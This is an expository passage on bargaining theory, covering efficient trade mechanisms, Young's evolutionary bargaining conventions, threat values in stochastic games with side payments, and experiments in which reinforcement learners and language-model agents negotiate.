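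The difficulty is that giving both sides a reason to be honest can require outside money. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to remove every reason to lie is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, so that neither side's statement affects its own price. But then each side receives the whole gain from the sale, and someone else has to cover the difference between the two payments. This subsidy averages 1/6, which equals the average total gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no fully efficient procedure can use a smaller average subsidy.

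Without a subsidy, the best procedure for this case completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. For example, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they miss a sale that would have produced a gain of 0.2. Only 56% of the worthwhile sales take place, but they include the most valuable ones and produce 84% of the possible gain.

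A price fixed in advance gives buyers and sellers no reason to lie about their values, but it loses other sales. At a price of 1/2, the same buyers and sellers would realize 75% of the possible gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that some fixed price always realizes at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

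The theorem requires values that can fall anywhere in their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite show why with an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with even chances. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both agree is then fully efficient. The theorem also requires the two parties' values to be independent, so it does not directly cover rivals with private information about who would win a fight, since that information changes what a fight is worth to both of them.

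### Learning from past bargains

Bargainers may also be unsure what the other side will demand, and can look to earlier bargains for guidance. Peyton Young modelled this in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). Members of two large groups, such as landlords and tenants, meet in pairs to divide a pie of size 1. Each names the share they want. If the two demands add up to no more than 1, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

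Each player looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands and picks the best reply to that sample. Occasionally, a player demands some other share by mistake. Without mistakes, play settles into a convention, in which every landlord asks for the same share x and every tenant for 1 − x. Any division can become a convention. But occasionally enough mistakes accumulate to move play from one convention to another. If mistakes are rare, play spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes the most mistakes to overturn.

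Suppose players can change their demands in steps of 0.01, and some tenants have mistakenly asked for 0.01 more than usual. A landlord whose sample contains a fraction f of these higher demands can keep asking for x, which succeeds with probability 1 − f, or ask for x − 0.01, which always succeeds. The lower demand is better once f exceeds 0.01/x. For tenants facing landlords who ask for 0.01 too much, the threshold is 0.01/(1 − x).

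Now suppose that landlords look at 200 past demands and tenants at 100. The number of mistakes in a sample at which each side starts to give way is about:

| Landlords' share | Landlords give way after | Tenants give way after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 mistakes | 2 mistakes |
| 2/3 | 3 mistakes | 3 mistakes |
| 4/5 | 2.5 mistakes | 5 mistakes |

A convention's stability depends on the side that is easier to dislodge from it, so the division that lasts gives the landlords 2/3. In general, each group's share is proportional to the size of its samples. Players with larger samples do better because a few unusual demands make up a smaller part of what they see. If sample sizes differ within a group, the members with the smallest samples matter most, since the fewest mistakes can change what they do.

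With equal samples, the surviving division is Nash's solution to within one step, although the parties don't know or use Nash's axioms. This remains true when payoffs are not proportional to shares. Let u be a landlord's payoff and v a tenant's. The fractions that make them give way are then proportional to u′/u and v′/v, each party's relative loss from a slightly smaller share. Setting these equal gives the condition for maximizing u × v. If the samples differ in size, their sizes become exponents in that product.

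*Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) added players who anticipate the other side's best reply and respond to that. Nash's solution still holds if everyone is equally well informed.

It is more sensitive to the kind of mistakes that players make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares four assumptions for a related game in which the two sides have to agree on a contract:

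| | Players err in any direction | Players err only in ways that could benefit them |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes are equally likely | Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution | Nash's solution |
| Costly mistakes are less likely | A new "logit" solution | Equal gains for both sides |

Nash's solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the equal-gains solution all give the same split when the sides divide money that both value equally and can share in any proportion. The splits can differ when something limits the possible deals, as the cap on payments did in an earlier example.

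Young's players learn what others will accept, but they already know the size of the pie and that they get nothing if they disagree. A record of past agreements would give them little information about a fallback that nobody had used.

### Estimating what a threat is worth

In a long game, the value of a threat depends on everything that could happen after the players carry it out. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, estimate this value for Markov games. For two players, they need the share found earlier for every state. That share is half of the best joint payoff plus or minus half of the value of the threat game.

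Their algorithm starts with a guess of each player's value in each state. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each pair of actions, add each player's immediate payoff to the discounted guess for the next state. This turns every state into a one-round game.
2. Find the largest joint payoff s in that game, and the value d of the zero-sum game over the difference between the players' payoffs.
3. Replace the guesses with (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2.

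The sum of the two players' guesses and the difference between them change independently, and each converges to a single answer for the same reason as in Shapley's method for zero-sum Markov games. To carry out the bargain, the players choose the joint action with the highest total value and make a side payment in every state. Each player receives its value minus what that action would bring it, now and later. These payments always add up to zero.

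With three or more players, coalitions can make threats too, and the method has two versions. One computes what each coalition could gain over the remaining players if the two sides fought for the rest of the game. The other considers only the next move and uses the players' estimated values for what follows. The two versions give the same result for two players, but not always for more.

Chen and colleagues tested both on small grids. In one game, players A, B and C each head for a goal worth 100, each move costs 1, and no two players can share a square. The game ends as soon as anyone reaches a goal, and B starts closest to its own. B could therefore finish first and leave the others with nothing, so they pay it to wait:

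| | A and C each pay | B ends up with | A and C each end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats over the whole game | 32.0 | 161.6 | 62.0 |
| Threats one move ahead | 44.2 | 185.9 | 49.8 |

B's position comes out strongest in both versions, but its value differs between them. In a second game, four players can each go to a private goal or race for a shared one. When they followed a method without side payments, all four raced and each won a quarter of the time, which gave each an expected payoff of 24.0. With side payments, they took turns moving into position and all reached their private goals.

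The number of coalitions doubles with each added player, so Chen and colleagues also tried estimating values from a random sample of coalitions. In a game with 12 players, sampling 3,000 coalitions instead of listing all 4,096 cut the running time by a little over a third. The largest error was 0.33 for whole-game threats and 0.13 for one-move threats, in a game where the final payoffs are 1 or −2 per step.

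The word "learning" in their title needs a qualification, because the program had a complete description of each game, including the payoffs of every action. It calculated the threats without anyone carrying them out. Players who had to learn from experience would face a harder problem, since they see the joint payoff s whenever they cooperate but learn nothing about d from a threat that nobody carries out.

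Suppose the attacker and the defender in the two-site game settle in every round and do not know how a fight would go. They could hold test fights to find out. The attacker's take per round at equilibrium has a standard deviation of 0.75, so estimating the average to within about 0.1 requires about 56 fights. If each fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, these fights reduce their combined payoff by 56.

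In return, the sides correct the payment by about 0.1 per round, which only moves money from one to the other. As long as the payment stays between 0.25 and 1.25, an error in it wastes nothing. The two sides together therefore have no reason to test, although a side that thinks it is underpaid may want to. The tests might also mislead, because both sides would know that the results would determine later payments.

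Optimism protects a learner in a zero-sum game with unknown payoffs, but it makes bargaining worse. An attacker that assumes the best about a fight it has never seen expects to take 3 and lose 0.5 by fighting, for a net gain of 2.5. An equally optimistic defender expects to lose only 0.5 if they fight. No payment satisfies both, so they fight until experience makes at least one of them less optimistic.

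### Programs that bargain

In some experiments, programs learn to bargain by trial and error, often in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the responder gets almost nothing. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), players that use Q-learning arrive at fairer divisions than players that imitate their more successful neighbours. Q-learning players reach the fairest divisions when they give weight to both past experience and future rewards.

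Other experiments use language models, which do not learn from one negotiation to the next but can learn about their opponent during the conversation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. Both agents knew how much each of them lost through delay. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu compared the results with the game's equilibrium:

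| | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gain, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models found good deals but took too long. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

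Buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If both sides had known the demand, Rubinstein's formula would have given the buyer about 43%, averaged over the same conditions. This is only a rough benchmark, because private information should help the buyer somewhat.

Patience mattered far more, with the discount factors in the agents' instructions accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. This fits Rubinstein's theory and evidence about people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But whoever deploys an agent can instruct it to act more patient than its owner is. Both agents in the experiment took the stated discount factors as true, whereas a real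 opponent would have reason to doubt them, just as the attacker has reason to doubt a defender that says its costs are low.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what the agents knew. A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged two, four or six messages about a price. In one condition the agents knew only whether a profitable price existed, and in another they knew the cost and the value. The researchers scored each outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split of the gain, which is Nash's solution. A 75:25 split scores 0.75 and a 90:10 split scores 0.36.

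With four messages, full information raised the agreement rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 70% to 93%, as the theory of private information would suggest. But the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, because an agent that knew the most the other could give up could ask for nearly that much. With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to one.

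Such lopsided deals are far from Nash's solution but close to the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium. The last message can only accept or reject, so whoever starts also makes the final offer, whether the limit is two, four or six messages. Delay carries no penalty, so with full information the starter should get almost everything under each limit. Some models moved away from this prediction when allowed more messages. As the limit rose from two to six, the average score of agreements rose from 0.24 to 0.92 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the prediction. With six messages, its sellers took 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they did not.

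Full information could also prevent deals. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. When the agents knew everyone's exact costs and values instead of only their ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realized 64.1% of the possible gain, down from 94.6%, and Grok 4.7 agents realized 62.1%, down from 97.4%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so offers often fell below asking prices. Two sides can know the size of the gain without knowing how to divide it, and when each can name only one price, both may try to claim most of it.
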